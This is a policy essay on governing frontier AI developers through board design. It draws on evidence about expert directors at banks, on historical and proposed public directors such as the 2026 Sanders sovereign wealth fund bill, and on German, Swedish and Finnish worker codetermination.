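| Gamble succeeds | $110m | $18m | $0 |
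| Gamble fails | $86m | $0 | $6m |
| Gamble, on average | $98m | $9m | $3m |

On average, the gamble loses $2 million overall, but shareholders gain $1 million because the insurer bears part of the loss. A director who does not understand the deal may block it out of caution, while one who understands it and is loyal to shareholders will vote for it. Expertise makes directors better at pursuing whatever goal they have, and in these banks the goal was shareholder value.

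Financial experts on bank boards may not have caused the risk-taking. A bank that wants to make complicated bets may recruit directors who understand them, and Minton and colleagues had no instrumental variable to rule that out. Boards also changed too little from year to year for them to compare each bank before and after an expert joined. In the published version, *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), Minton, Taillard and Williamson did reject one alternative explanation, that powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve their plans without question.

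The results also depend on how a study defines expertise. Fernandes and Fich, working at about the same time as Minton and colleagues, measured it as directors' average years in banking and got very different results. Minton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to that choice. The effect of expertise also depends on the task. Agrawal and Chadha found in 2005 that companies whose boards had more financial expertise had to correct their published accounts less often. Shareholders want accurate accounts, so on that task a skilled director who is loyal to them also serves everyone else.

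### German boards that lacked experts

Studies in several countries have favoured expertise. A much-cited one is Hau and Thum's *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* (2009), which examined the careers of 593 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks. In Germany, a supervisory board oversees a separate board of managers. The study scored each member on education, financial experience and management experience, using questions such as whether they had ever worked in a bank. Governments owned 13 of the 29 banks and had put politicians and officials on the boards. Financial competence on the study's index was about three times higher at the private banks, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine.

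Allowing for size, the state-owned banks lost about three times as much as private banks from the start of 2007 to the autumn of 2008. Losses were higher where boards knew less about finance. Banks might have had weak boards for reasons connected with their losses, so Hau and Thum used the number of political appointees as an instrument for board competence. Public ownership, not a bank's results, determined how many politicians sat on its board, and politicians were less likely to know finance. The estimate still suggested that boards' lack of financial competence was a cause of the losses.

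The weak point is the assumption that politicians affected losses only through their lack of knowledge. They might also have pushed a bank to keep growing, or protected a failing line of business because it employed voters. Hau and Thum did check whether state banks had paid too little to attract good managers, and found that executives there earned only 9.5% less than at private banks. They could calculate losses for only 25 banks, a small sample for separating the board's effect from other differences between public and private banks.

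Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, found the opposite in the same country. Among 200 regional cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009, those whose boards had more financial expertise took more risk and performed no better. They suspect that the entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident. Another possibility is that expertise matters most at large banks trading complex securities, where directors need it even to recognize the danger.

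More recent work has not settled the matter. In *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, Hau, Radach and Thum (2024) list the main studies of the past 15 years, from countries including Spain and Saudi Arabia, and conclude that most link competent boards to better performance. They concede that this is not direct evidence of cause, but think it unclear why a successful bank would pay for a competent board that did not help it. However, good directors may prefer to join successful banks, which weakens this argument. Their table also omits the studies by Minton and colleagues and by Froneberg and colleagues. In *Corporate Governance and Bank Risk-taking*, Srivastav and Hagendorff call the wider literature "seemingly conflicting", which seems fair.

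Since 2009, Germany has required supervisory board members to have the knowledge, skills and experience for the job, and its financial regulator can reject them. For the 2024 study, Hau and colleagues scored the 17 remaining banks from the original sample again in 2023. Board competence had risen only slightly, the ranking of the banks had barely changed, and public banks still lagged well behind. The regulator had turned down very few candidates since 2010, which Hau and colleagues attribute to a legal standard they consider too soft to justify a rejection. A fit-and-proper test for directors of AI developers would need thresholds that a screener can apply.

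### Harm to people who own no shares

The bank that sells shares at the bottom of the market and the bank that gambles with insured deposits show that risk to shareholders differs from risk to outsiders. Velikonja argues more generally that independent directors guard investors against disloyal managers but have little reason to stop misconduct, such as price fixing and bribery, that takes money from others and gives it to investors. She cites researchers who estimate that nearly 23% of public companies pay significant bribes and that a briber has a 6.4% chance of getting caught. With the odds of detection that low, a board loyal to shareholders has a weak financial reason to look for bribery.

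She also argues that investors and managers like independent boards because such boards ward off more serious regulation. After a scandal, Congress has to act, and requiring independent directors is cheap and sounds fair. She suggests that banks would much rather accept an independent risk committee than the Volcker Rule, which limits their trading for their own profit. Between 2000 and 2013, the share of independent directors at large American companies rose from 78% to 85%, although research had shown little benefit.

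Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor whose account Velikonja disputes, thinks independent boards made managers more faithful to shareholders, and that comparisons between companies cannot detect this because all the companies improved together. Even if he is right, faithfulness to shareholders does not help people who live near a dangerous plant. Velikonja would abolish independence requirements and regulate the harms directly. That goes too far for AI, where directors might sit on the board for a public purpose and regulators may not yet know what to prohibit. Her political warning is harder to dismiss, because legislators who have just required safety directors may feel they have dealt with AI risk.

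These researchers measured profits, share prices, capital and the risk of default, not product recalls, workplace injuries, pollution or accidents. Anyone who claims that independent or expert directors prevent physical harm needs evidence other than the bank studies.

### From banks to AI developers

The finding most likely to apply to AI developers is that outside directors need information. At a frontier developer, directors have to judge tests that only the company's staff have run, on models that nobody outside has used. If the company is unlisted, outside directors may also have no useful forecasts from stock analysts. Duchin and colleagues would predict that outside directors do worst in such a company. They measured profit, but access to information seems just as relevant to safety, since a director who cannot interpret a test result may delay a harmless model or approve a dangerous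 one. A company that adds independent directors without changing the information they receive should expect little from them.

The lesson about loyalty also applies to AI developers. An AI expert with an ordinary director's duties may see more clearly than other directors how much an early release would earn, and may vote for it. Like a deposit insurer, outsiders would bear the losses from a disaster, but no premium or capital rule protects them. A director appointed to protect safety therefore needs a different duty as well as expertise. Becoming a public benefit corporation only partly meets this need, because directors must then balance the public's interests with shareholders', but only shareholders can enforce that duty.

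None of these studies examined directors who had both deep expertise and a public mission. The closest case is the German state banks, which have a poor record and whose government-chosen directors often knew little about finance. This suggests that good intentions do not replace knowledge, not that public appointees are bad for safety. A rule for safety seats should therefore test competence no matter who makes the appointment.

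The bank evidence is least useful for rare catastrophes. Suppose six developers each run a 1% risk of a disaster every year, and better boards would halve it. The chance of no disaster in ten years is then about 55% with ordinary boards and 74% with better ones, so a decade without a disaster would be only weak evidence that the reform had worked. Similarly, banks with more experts on their boards looked better run in 2006, but judging them on that year's returns would have led to the wrong conclusion about how they would cope with a crisis.

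Researchers studying banks could measure risk before it turned into losses, using capital ratios and the price of insuring debt. Studies of AI developers need similar measures. Possible ones include tests that a company skipped before a release, the time between a worrying result and a decision about it, how often directors delayed a model, and what happened to concerns that staff raised. None is as well established as a capital ratio, and a company could learn to look good on all of them, but data on them would accumulate in years rather than decades.

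There are too few developers of advanced AI for ordinary statistics to separate the effect of a board from everything else about its company. Hau and Thum struggled to do this even with 25 banks. Privately owned developers have no daily share prices, which Erkens and colleagues relied on, and even a listed developer's share price would reflect the harm from a disaster only up to the company's value. A law that changed every board on the same day would leave no comparison group. Legislators could start the requirement at different dates for different developers. A few months' difference might show whether directors began to ask for more tests or to delay releases, but not whether anyone was safer.

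Investors may matter as much as directors. In the bank data, institutional ownership was associated with more risk before the crisis, but board independence was not. The pattern may not hold for AI developers, whose big investors include suppliers such as Microsoft, with different motives from a pension fund's. It is still a reason to look at who elects the rest of the board, since directors chosen by investors can outvote three safety directors every time.

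## Letting the public or a regulator choose directors

Directors chosen by investors can outvote safety directors, so some reformers would have a government, a regulator or the public choose part of the board. These public directors would represent interests other than shareholders'. American presidents have named directors to a few private companies since the early nineteenth century. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont applied the idea to AI with a bill that would give the government half the shares of every large AI company.

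A drafter must decide who appoints and removes these directors, how many seats they fill, whether they owe loyalty to the company or the public, and what they may disclose. Congress usually specified the number of seats but was vague about whom its appointees owed loyalty to, which may help explain why they had so little effect.

### The case from the 1970s

Christopher Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California, made the best-known argument for public directors in *Where the Law Ends* (1975). "The people who call the shots don't bear the risks," he concluded. A fine falls on shareholders, and the managers responsible may have left by the time a court imposes it. Legislators also tend to learn about a new hazard after the company's own scientists do, so Stone wanted public representatives inside the company, where the information is. He proposed general public directors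 for the largest companies, and special public directors with a narrower task for companies that kept breaking the law in one area and for industries with a recognised hazard.

The special director suits AI developers better. This director would need to understand dangerous-capability tests but not the company's pay policy or property deals, and would be easier to judge because the job is specific.

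Jones and Goldberg (1982), in *Governing the Large Corporation*, defended public directors while conceding that government appointees might or might not make companies behave acceptably. They argued that somebody with a public mandate should take part when a company makes choices for society, because nobody elected its managers to make them. *Reflections on Public Interest Directors*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, treated the proposal as one that lawyers could no longer ignore, even if its time had not come. Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner, preferred a broader plan for federal chartering.

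In The Nation, *To Guarantee Corporate Responsibility, Open the Boardroom Door* later proposed that the Securities and Exchange Commission license public directors by examination and assign one to each large listed company for three years. A levy of perhaps 0.1% of revenue would pay for them, which is $20 million a year for a company with $20 billion in sales. The director would have to tell regulators about likely lawbreaking or a material risk of substantial harm, but could not otherwise volunteer confidential information. The proposal relies on other directors behaving better when an outsider hears what they say, so the public director would not need to win a vote.

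### How presidents' appointees behaved

The president appointed five of the 25 directors of the Second Bank of the United States, a mostly private company that Congress chartered in 1816. During Andrew Jackson's campaign against the bank, its managers kept the government directors off the committees that did the real work. In 1833 those directors reported the bank's spending on political printing to Jackson, who used their report to justify withdrawing the government's deposits. Jackson's opponents saw the directors as partisans because of their closeness to him, and the Senate refused to confirm them for another term.

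Congress wrote a more careful rule for the Union Pacific, which built part of the first transcontinental railway with government loans and land. From 1864 the U.S. president appointed five of the company's 20 directors. These five could not own shares in the company, at least one of them had to sit on every committee, and they reported to the Secretary of the Interior.

The rule did not keep the government directors honest. The railway's leading shareholders hired Crédit Mobilier, a construction company they controlled, at inflated prices and distributed its shares among members of Congress. In February 1873 the House censured James Brooks, a government director and New York congressman, for using both positions to obtain Crédit Mobilier shares for himself or his family. Four days later Congress opened the railway's books to the Treasury, in a provision that survives in *Title LXIV.-Railways*,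 part of the federal Revised Statutes. Inspectors no longer had to rely on a director to describe the accounts.

The government directors continued to report. In 1886 Grover Cleveland sent the Senate copies of every report they had made since the first of them were appointed, with a *Special Message*. That year the Department of the Interior's *Letter from the Secretary of the Interior* forwarded another report, in which they suggested legislation. They could inform Congress, but the 15 directors elected by shareholders could outvote them.

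Comsat, the private company that Congress created in 1962 to run America's part of a satellite network, had 15 directors. The president appointed three with the Senate's consent, the telephone and telegraph companies elected six, and the remaining shareholders elected six. Lyndon Johnson's first choices in 1964 were the chairman of General Motors, the president of the AFL-CIO union federation and the president of the University of California. All three had demanding jobs elsewhere, the statute gave them no staff or separate duties, and it is hard to name a Comsat decision that they changed.

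When the telephone companies and the other shareholders disagreed, the president's three directors could give either side a majority of nine to six. A minority of directors can therefore decide a vote when the others are divided. On an AI developer's board where founders, investors and safety trustees each hold seats, two public directors might decide a close vote.

Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from lenders, became a shareholder-owned company in 1968, with five presidential appointees on its board. By the 1990s they held five of 18 seats and served one-year terms. The statute required some of them to come from home building, mortgage lending and real estate, industries that profited when Fannie Mae grew. The appointees owed the company the same duties as the directors elected by shareholders. They were on the board during the years when Fannie Mae misstated its accounts, which regulators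 exposed in 2004. George W. Bush's administration let the seats go empty that year, and Congress abolished them in 2008. Fannie Mae took on its riskiest loans after the seats were empty, so its collapse in September 2008 is little evidence for or against public directors.

Sweden began placing government-appointed directors on commercial banks' boards in the early 1970s, mainly to give the state some insight into the banks. The banks continued to operate, which is some evidence against the concern that a public director paralyses a board. There is little evidence that these directors changed lending decisions.

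The appointees in these cases had too few votes, duties to serve shareholders, or personal reasons not to object. None of these companies had a well-staffed public director with a clear public duty, so the cases do not show what one would do.

### Half the shares for the public

The Sanders bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would change both the votes and the duty. An AI company with more than $200 million in yearly sales would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury 50% of every class of its stock. The shares would go into a fund under a new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, which would vote them.

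Suppose a company has 100 shares with one vote each, and its founder owns 50.1% of them. To give the fund half the shares, the company must issue it 100 new ones, since 50 would make up only a third of the new total. The founder's portion of the votes then falls from 50.1% to about 25%.

That result depends on the fund's share of the votes matching its share of the stock. Suppose instead that the founder holds ten shares with ten votes each and other investors hold 90 ordinary shares with one vote each, so the founder has 100 of the 190 votes. If the fund received 100 ordinary shares, it and the founder would each have about 34% of the votes. The bill requires that the fund receive shares of each class, so it would get ten founder shares and 90 ordinary ones, giving it 50% of the votes and leaving the founder with about 26%. A drafter who wants the fund to have control as well as income should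 copy that clause.

The tax would apply again whenever the company issued more shares, including shares for staff. If investors put in $10 billion, the fund would own half of the enlarged company, so the existing private owners would lose $5 billion to the fund. Frontier developers raise money often, so the tax could slow them more than the public directors would.

Leading politicians and executives have proposed smaller stakes. Sam Altman told Sanders that he wanted the public to have equity in AI companies but could not support 50% (Fortune, 2026). By July he was suggesting 5% of each leading company, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Even 5% in new voting shares would reduce a founder's 50.1% of the votes to 47.6%. President Trump was also interested in the government owning part of the AI companies, and his administration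 had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*).

Sanders thinks the smaller offers would not give the public enough say. He told the Associated Press (2026) that executives might give back 5% to "buy off the public", but he wanted the public to have "a significant seat at the table".

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, but the bill will lapse before then if it hasn't passed, and Trump could veto a reintroduced version.

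### What half the votes would buy

Sanders's bill does not guarantee the government equal representation on each company's board. It requires the commission to elect "the largest number" of directors that its shares entitle it to, and that number depends on the company's rules for electing directors. Press reports have nonetheless described the plan as giving the government equal representation. MEAWW's *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own half of the nation's largest AI* made this claim before Sanders introduced the bill, and 杨 (2026), in *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税*, relayed it from Bloomberg on the day he introduced it.

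If a company has one class of shares and elects all nine directors at once, the nine candidates with the most votes win under ordinary voting.

| How the private shareholders vote | Seats the fund wins |
|---|---|
| All of them vote for the same rival candidates | None: the election is tied and the sitting directors stay |
| Some abstain or split their votes | All nine |
| The company uses cumulative voting, which lets shareholders pile their votes on a few candidates | Four, with the ninth seat tied |

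In a listed company some shareholders always fail to vote, so the fund would probably win every seat. In a private company whose owners act together, it might win none, and a Delaware court could appoint a custodian to break the deadlock. The fund would get about half the seats only through cumulative voting, which few large companies use, or a negotiated settlement. If Congress wants the fund to have half the seats, it should require that by law.

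The commission would also have less power to block decisions than Sen. Bernie Sanders's office suggests. According to the office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the commission would use its shares to "block decisions that hurt the American people". With half the votes, it could block a merger or a charter amendment, which need shareholder approval. But managers do not ask shareholders before they train or release a model, and they may not ask the board either. An evenly split board cannot pass a resolution telling them to stop. Equal representation would give the commission a veto over training and release only if the statute required a board majority to approve them, and the bill has no such clause.

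The bill has two more gaps, both concerning power that does not come from ordinary shares. Anthropic's outside trust can appoint directors because it holds a special class of stock. The Treasury would apparently receive as many of those shares as the trust holds, so neither could choose a director without the other. A founder whose veto comes from a contract with the company would keep it, because the bill would give the Treasury only matching equity. The tax would start 90 days after enactment, which leaves time to write such contracts.

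The sales threshold is also not well suited to safety. It covers data centres, chips and robotics, but a laboratory that trained a dangerous model would owe no tax if it sold nothing, even if it used the model internally. A threshold designed to address catastrophic risk would be based on computing power, which the bill already uses to define AI services, instead of sales.

### A duty that overrides shareholders

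The bill goes further on directors' loyalty than any of the older statutes. The fund's directors must advance worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even where this conflicts with the company's financial interests. The bill overrides state company law on this point, including the duty of public benefit corporations to balance interests. Nobody could sue the directors for advancing those goals. This removes the main defect of the Fannie Mae seats, but the five goals are unranked, so a director could still approve a dangerous product because it seems good for jobs.

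The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objects in *An End to AI Competition?* that shareholders would lose their protection against what would ordinarily be a breach of duty. They would lose just part of it, because the immunity covers only lawsuits against directors for advancing the public goals. Shareholders could still sue a director who took a bribe or passed secrets to a rival. Without the immunity, investors could sue a safety director for delaying a profitable release, which would make the director much less useful.

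The fund's payments would create a subtler conflict, because voters who expected a cheque would have a reason to want profitable releases. Sanders's office expects the fund to be worth about $7 trillion and to pay out 5% a year, or more than $1,000 a person. Sanders says taxpayers would lose nothing if AI companies failed, and it is true that the government would pay nothing for the shares. But the payments are supposed to come from dividends, because the fund could not sell its shares, and he acknowledged to Roll Call's reporters that many AI companies make no profit.

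In the invented example of a company that could earn $10 billion from a risky early release, the public's half of the gain would be $5 billion. The public would also expect to lose $4.25 billion, half of the shareholders' expected loss, and to bear up to $50 billion of harm, so a director serving the public would refuse the release. If the harm fell evenly across the world and the director counted only Americans, their share of it would be about $2 billion, and the losses would only narrowly exceed the gain. Dividends could therefore change a decision when most of the damage falls abroad.

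### Owning every rival at once

American Action Forum also warns that public directors at competing companies would pursue the same goals and vote alike, which would weaken competition. Federal law already limits when one person can sit on the boards of two competitors. The bill forbids the commission from voting its shares in a way that coordinates rivals' "competitive conduct", but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this. It expects firms to use their public directors to lobby for rules that keep out newcomers, or to win government contracts. It also fears that other directors would change their votes to avoid government retaliation.

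The last two worries are plausible for any public seat. The competition argument applies differently to safety, because the best reason to own half of every developer is that nobody would then gain by cutting corners first. If the commission told its directors at two companies to hold back comparable models until both passed the same test, it would probably breach the ban. Austin (2026) notes in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the companies have described antitrust law as the main obstacle to coordinating on safety. The bill needs an exception for published safety conditions that apply equally to every company, but it should keep the ban for prices and customers.

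Common ownership would also weaken the staff's threat to leave, which defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Halving the value of their shares would give employees a strong reason to leave, but a large American rival would be subject to the same tax. To avoid it, they would have to move abroad or join a company too small to be taxed.

### Who directs the public's directors

The president would appoint the commission's seven members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent. The Senate majority leader would supply the lists of names for four seats and the Speaker of the House for three. No more than four members could belong to one party. Sanders's office calls the lists bipartisan, but these majority-party leaders would write all of them and consult the minority's senior committee members on only five. A party holding both houses and the presidency could fill four seats with its own members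 and the other three with sympathetic independents.

Sanders's official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes one commissioner as representing AI safety expertise. The bill itself requires only experience in the "development, deployment, or governance" of AI, so a former head of product could take the seat two years after leaving a developer.

Under the bill, the president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Eleven days after Sanders introduced it, the Supreme Court struck down the same protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. The Court held that officials who exercise executive power must answer to the president. On the same day it upheld protection for governors of the Federal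 Reserve because of the Fed's distinct history. Sanders's commission would vote shares instead of issuing rules, so its lawyers could argue that it exercises no executive power. But it would carry out a mandate from Congress against private companies, which is close to how the Court described executive power. A drafter should assume that the president could dismiss the commissioners at will.

A president who opposed slowing AI development could use the fund's votes to elect directors who would push a hesitant company to release sooner. According to Austin, Trump threatened frontier developers in the autumn of 2026 with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development. Austin also cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down, so directors elected this way could be working against what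 most of the public wants.

The Congressional Research Service points to safeguards that the Court has not questioned, such as requiring a minimum number of members before a commission acts, or a supermajority for its decisions. If five of the seven commissioners had to agree, at least one would have to come from outside the president's party. But these rules could also leave the commission unable to act. Under Delaware's default rule, a majority of shares must be present at a shareholders' meeting, so if the commission could not agree to attend, a company half-owned by the fund could hold no valid meeting and its sitting directors would stay. A company that had lowered the requirement to one-third could go ahead without the fund. The statute should therefore specify how the fund's votes count when the commission is deadlocked, for example by counting them against any proposal to weaken the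 safety framework.

Spreading the appointments among several bodies would also make the public directors harder to capture as a group. A president who names every public director can replace or instruct all of them, but has less hold over directors chosen by a state attorney general, a court or a scientific academy. Those bodies have loyalties of their own, though, and somebody would have to coordinate the directors' staff and training.

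Preventing capture by the industry needs different rules. FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, must have more public governors than industry ones. But Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, report continuing concern about "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually pull the board away from public priorities. The Sanders bill guards against such conflicts among its commissioners by banning them from holding AI shares and making them wait five years before working for an AI company. These rules don't cover the people who would sit on the companies' boards, who need only be "qualified", so they would not stop a director from taking a favour as James Brooks did in 1867.

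The reporting rules also miss the fund's directors. The commission must publish its votes every quarter and, once a year, the main positions taken by commissioners who sit on company boards. But the bill bars commissioners from sitting on those boards, so the annual requirement, read literally, would cover nobody. It should cover the fund's directors. The bill should also state that these directors may give confidential test results to the commission's cleared staff and to a safety regulator. Otherwise a director who learned of a dangerous model would have to guess whether reporting it was lawful.

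The bill also does not provide for dismissing a bad representative. Delaware's default rule requires a majority vote to remove a director, so the fund, with exactly half the votes, could not remove its own director, and neither could the private shareholders. This would usefully protect a director who annoyed both sides, but it would also protect a corrupt one. A fixed three-year term, with removal by an independent tribunal for listed kinds of misconduct, would keep most of the protection while allowing a corrupt director to be removed.

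## Giving workers seats on the board

Employees already know the company, whereas an outside public director depends on managers to explain it. A few employees also run the tests that reveal whether a model is dangerous. Several European countries have codetermination, employees' legal right to elect some of a company's directors, and reformers in Europe and the United States now want it for the AI age. European legislators had in mind workers who live on their wages, but many people at frontier developers also own shares that could make them rich, which may affect how they vote.

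### Germany and Sweden

Large German companies have two boards. An executive board runs the business, and a supervisory board appoints the executive board's members, sets their pay and can dismiss them. Many company charters also require the supervisory board's approval for investments above a certain size. Worker representatives sit on the supervisory board with the same rights and duties as the shareholders' representatives.

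According to *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020), workers elect a third of the supervisory board at companies with 501 to 2,000 employees. At larger companies they elect half, but the chair, who generally represents shareholders, can break ties. If a board of 20 splits ten to ten over closing a factory, for example, the members vote again, and if they tie again the chair gets a second vote, so the shareholders' side wins. Workers have full parity only at coal, iron and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees, under a 1951 law, and a neutral member settles ties there.

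Non-managerial staff elect most worker representatives by secret ballot. At the largest companies, unions can nominate some outside candidates, and managerial staff send at least one representative. Many worker directors also serve on a works council, an elected body with legal rights over matters such as working hours, workplace safety and staffing changes. By most accounts, supervisory boards often vote unanimously, which may mean that worker directors are persuasive or that members argue beforehand.

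Swedish companies have a single board, as American ones do. Local unions that have a collective agreement with a company may appoint two directors if the company has at least 25 employees, and three if it has at least 1,000 and operates in several industries. Worker directors may not outnumber the other directors, and they take no part when the board discusses collective bargaining or strikes. Because the law sets a fixed number of seats, workers hold about a third of a small board and much less of a large one. The union requirement matters more for AI, because most American technology companies have no collective agreement and a copy of the Swedish law would give their staff no seats.

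### Three proposals and a seven-seat board

Isabelle Ferreras, a sociologist at the University of Louvain, calls employees "labor investors" because they put their work into a company as shareholders put in money. In *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, Ferreras (2025) argues that regulation is weak because AI changes quickly and its developers understand it sooner than any regulator. Rules therefore tend either to stifle useful work or to suit the companies. Cars were easier to regulate, she says, because a car is a clear object with a specific use, while AI developers keep revising what their systems are for. She wants the people who do that work to have power over the result.

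In her model, a company would be governed like a parliament with two chambers. The shareholders' board would stay, and staff would elect a second body. The two would choose the top managers together, and either could veto the company's main strategic decisions.

Ferreras was also lead author of a report that Spain's labour ministry commissioned and published in February 2026. *Towards a Right to Shape AI*, a booklet by the International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work for an Oxford conference that June, adapts the report to AI. The booklet would reserve a third of board seats for workers at companies with 50 to 1,000 employees, and half at larger ones. A collective agreement could instead give a company's works council the same voting weight as the board.

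The booklet also proposes that works councils be able to veto AI systems that affect how staff do their jobs. At a developer whose engineers write code with an unreleased model, that veto might cover internal deployment, which most board designs don't address. The committee mainly had in mind uses such as recruitment and monitoring, so a drafter who wants the veto to cover dangerous models should say so.

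*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), written by the Senate HELP Committee minority staff for Senator Sanders, is about jobs rather than dangerous models. It proposes that workers elect at least 45% of directors at large corporations, so that they help decide how their employers use AI.

| Rule | Worker seats on a board of seven |
|---|---|
| Swedish law | Two (29%) |
| One-third, in the Oxford booklet | Three (43%), or two if the law lets companies round down |
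| One-half, in the Oxford booklet | Impossible; four of eight with an extra seat |
| At least 45%, in the Senate staff report | Four (57%) |
| Ferreras's second chamber | None, but a veto from outside the board |

The 45% rule would give workers control of a company with a seven-seat board, because three seats is only 42.9% and they would need four. They would also control a board of nine. Eleven is the smallest board on which workers could meet the minimum and remain a minority. The Senate staff compare their rule with Germany's, under which shareholders nearly always have the last word, so they presumably wanted workers to have a large minority of seats. A drafter who wants that should set a maximum as well as a minimum.

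If workers hold half the seats, their power depends on the tie-break rule. If the chair breaks ties, as in Germany, workers have influence but no veto. If tied motions fail, four worker directors on an eight-member board can block any resolution, but they cannot block a release that managers never bring to the board. On a seven-member board, three worker directors can block a resolution only with the support of one more director, such as a public director or a safety expert.

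### What worker directors changed

The best evidence comes from Germany, where parliament ended the one-third rule in 1994 for new stock corporations with up to 500 employees. Under a last-minute compromise between the governing parties and the opposition, companies incorporated before 10 August that year had to keep their worker directors. Jäger and colleagues compared companies incorporated in the two years before that date with those incorporated in the two years after. They made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed, to account for any other differences between older and younger firms.

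The study found no detectable effect of worker directors on pay. Its main estimates ranged from 0.4% to 2.3%, and it could rule out gains of more than about 4%. Companies with worker directors had perhaps 55% to 80% more fixed assets per employee, though that estimate is rough. This runs against the 1979 prediction by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling that investment would dry up because workers would "eat up" a company they controlled. Output per employee was 2% to 8% higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

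The study's closest measure of risk is company survival. About half of the companies in each group still existed after 20 years, and worker directors made no clear difference to the bankruptcy rate. There is also indirect evidence from borrowing. Lin, Schmid and Xuan found in 2018 that German companies with workers in half their supervisory seats borrowed more, and on better terms. They explain this by the similar interests of lenders and employees, who both lose when the company fails but gain little when a gamble succeeds.

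That is encouraging for anyone who wants cautious directors, but the investment result is less encouraging. German worker directors seem to want their employer to be bigger and better equipped. At a frontier developer, better equipment means more chips and larger training runs.

Most of the companies in the 1994 study were also small, and it compared companies where workers held a third of the seats with companies where they held none. Giving workers half the seats may have a larger effect. Jäger and colleagues cite Jan Svejnar's 1981 study of the coal and steel law, which found wages about 6% higher but relied on industry-wide averages.

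Finland adopted a weaker law in 1991. Companies with at least 150 employees had to offer workers some form of representation, and the two sides negotiated what kind. If talks failed, workers could claim 20% of the seats on either the board or the management group, and the company chose which. Most companies settled on an advisory council. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared companies above and below the 150-employee threshold, before and after the law took effect.

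Output per worker rose by about 7% at the companies the law covered. During a deep recession, the yearly rate at which workers lost their jobs and became unemployed or left the workforce fell by about two percentage points, or 14%. Spells of sickness, the closest these studies come to measuring workplace safety, did not change. Voluntary moves to other employers hardly changed either, which gives little reason to expect worker seats to stop researchers leaving for a competitor.

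Evidence from Norway suggests that some of the apparent benefits of worker directors come from other characteristics of the companies that have them. Workers there can claim board seats at companies with 30 or more employees. Christine Blandhol, Magne Mogstad and two co-authors found in 2020 that companies with worker directors paid more and gave their staff steadier earnings. But these companies were also larger and more unionised, and once the economists accounted for that, the worker directors had little or no effect.

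Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022) review the research in *What Does Codetermination Do?* and conclude that codetermination has had no effect or small positive ones. One of their explanations is that existing laws give workers little authority. Another is that countries with such laws already had plenty of informal consultation, which American companies may lack. The evidence counts against the claim that worker directors ruin companies. It is much less informative about a body with the veto Ferreras proposes, and it doesn't address whether worker directors prevent harm to outsiders.

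### What AI staff know and what they own

Staff at a frontier developer may use a model for months before the public sees it, and they know which tests the company skipped. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. In an open letter the next month, current and former employees of AI companies wrote that they were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", but that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ferreras quotes the letter and argues that whistleblower protection is too weak a remedy, since a company can offset it with generous departure packages. A worker on the board could object without resigning or breaching confidentiality.

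Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, left in 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he believed that refusing would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not enforce such terms. Few employees would have taken that risk. By leaving, both men also lost any vote they might have had in a staff election, and the people most worried about a company are often the first to leave.

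Employees who stay have a financial reason to favour speed because they own shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls them "superstakeholders" and contrasts them with people on ordinary salaries. Salaried workers want a stable employer, because they could lose their jobs if a gamble fails and other people would get the profits if it succeeds. Owning shares reverses that preference by giving employees part of the profits. Fear of dismissal, which usually makes workers more cautious, is also weak in AI because skilled developers can quickly find other work.

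The invented company worth $850 billion could gain $10 billion from an early release, with a one-in-a-hundred chance of ruin. An engineer who holds $5 million of its shares would expect to gain about $59,000 from the rise in share value and lose $50,000 from the risk of ruin. If losing her job would cost her another $125,000 while she looked for a new one, that adds $1,250 to her expected loss. Her expected net gain from the release is about $7,600. A colleague with no shares gains nothing and expects to lose $1,250, so he is better off if the company waits.

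Worker directors need not vote for whatever raises the value of their shares. An engineer may dread a disaster, or dislike gambling with most of her savings. But because workers at an AI company may hold so much in shares, a rule that works at a German machine-maker might fail there. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit unless the board reinstated its chief executive. Given their shareholdings, that is a warning about whom they would elect. On a board with three safety directors, two investors and two workers, the workers would have the deciding votes. If their shares inclined them towards the investors, the safety directors would lose four to three.

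The same episode offers a better argument for worker directors. *Amoral Drift* speculates that OpenAI's board was too far from daily work to sense how staff and Microsoft would react. A trusted employee on the board might have told the other directors that they needed to explain themselves first. This argument supports a worker seat as a source of information, much as Finnish workers used their councils, and does not require giving staff control.

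### Reducing the conflict, and the price of doing so

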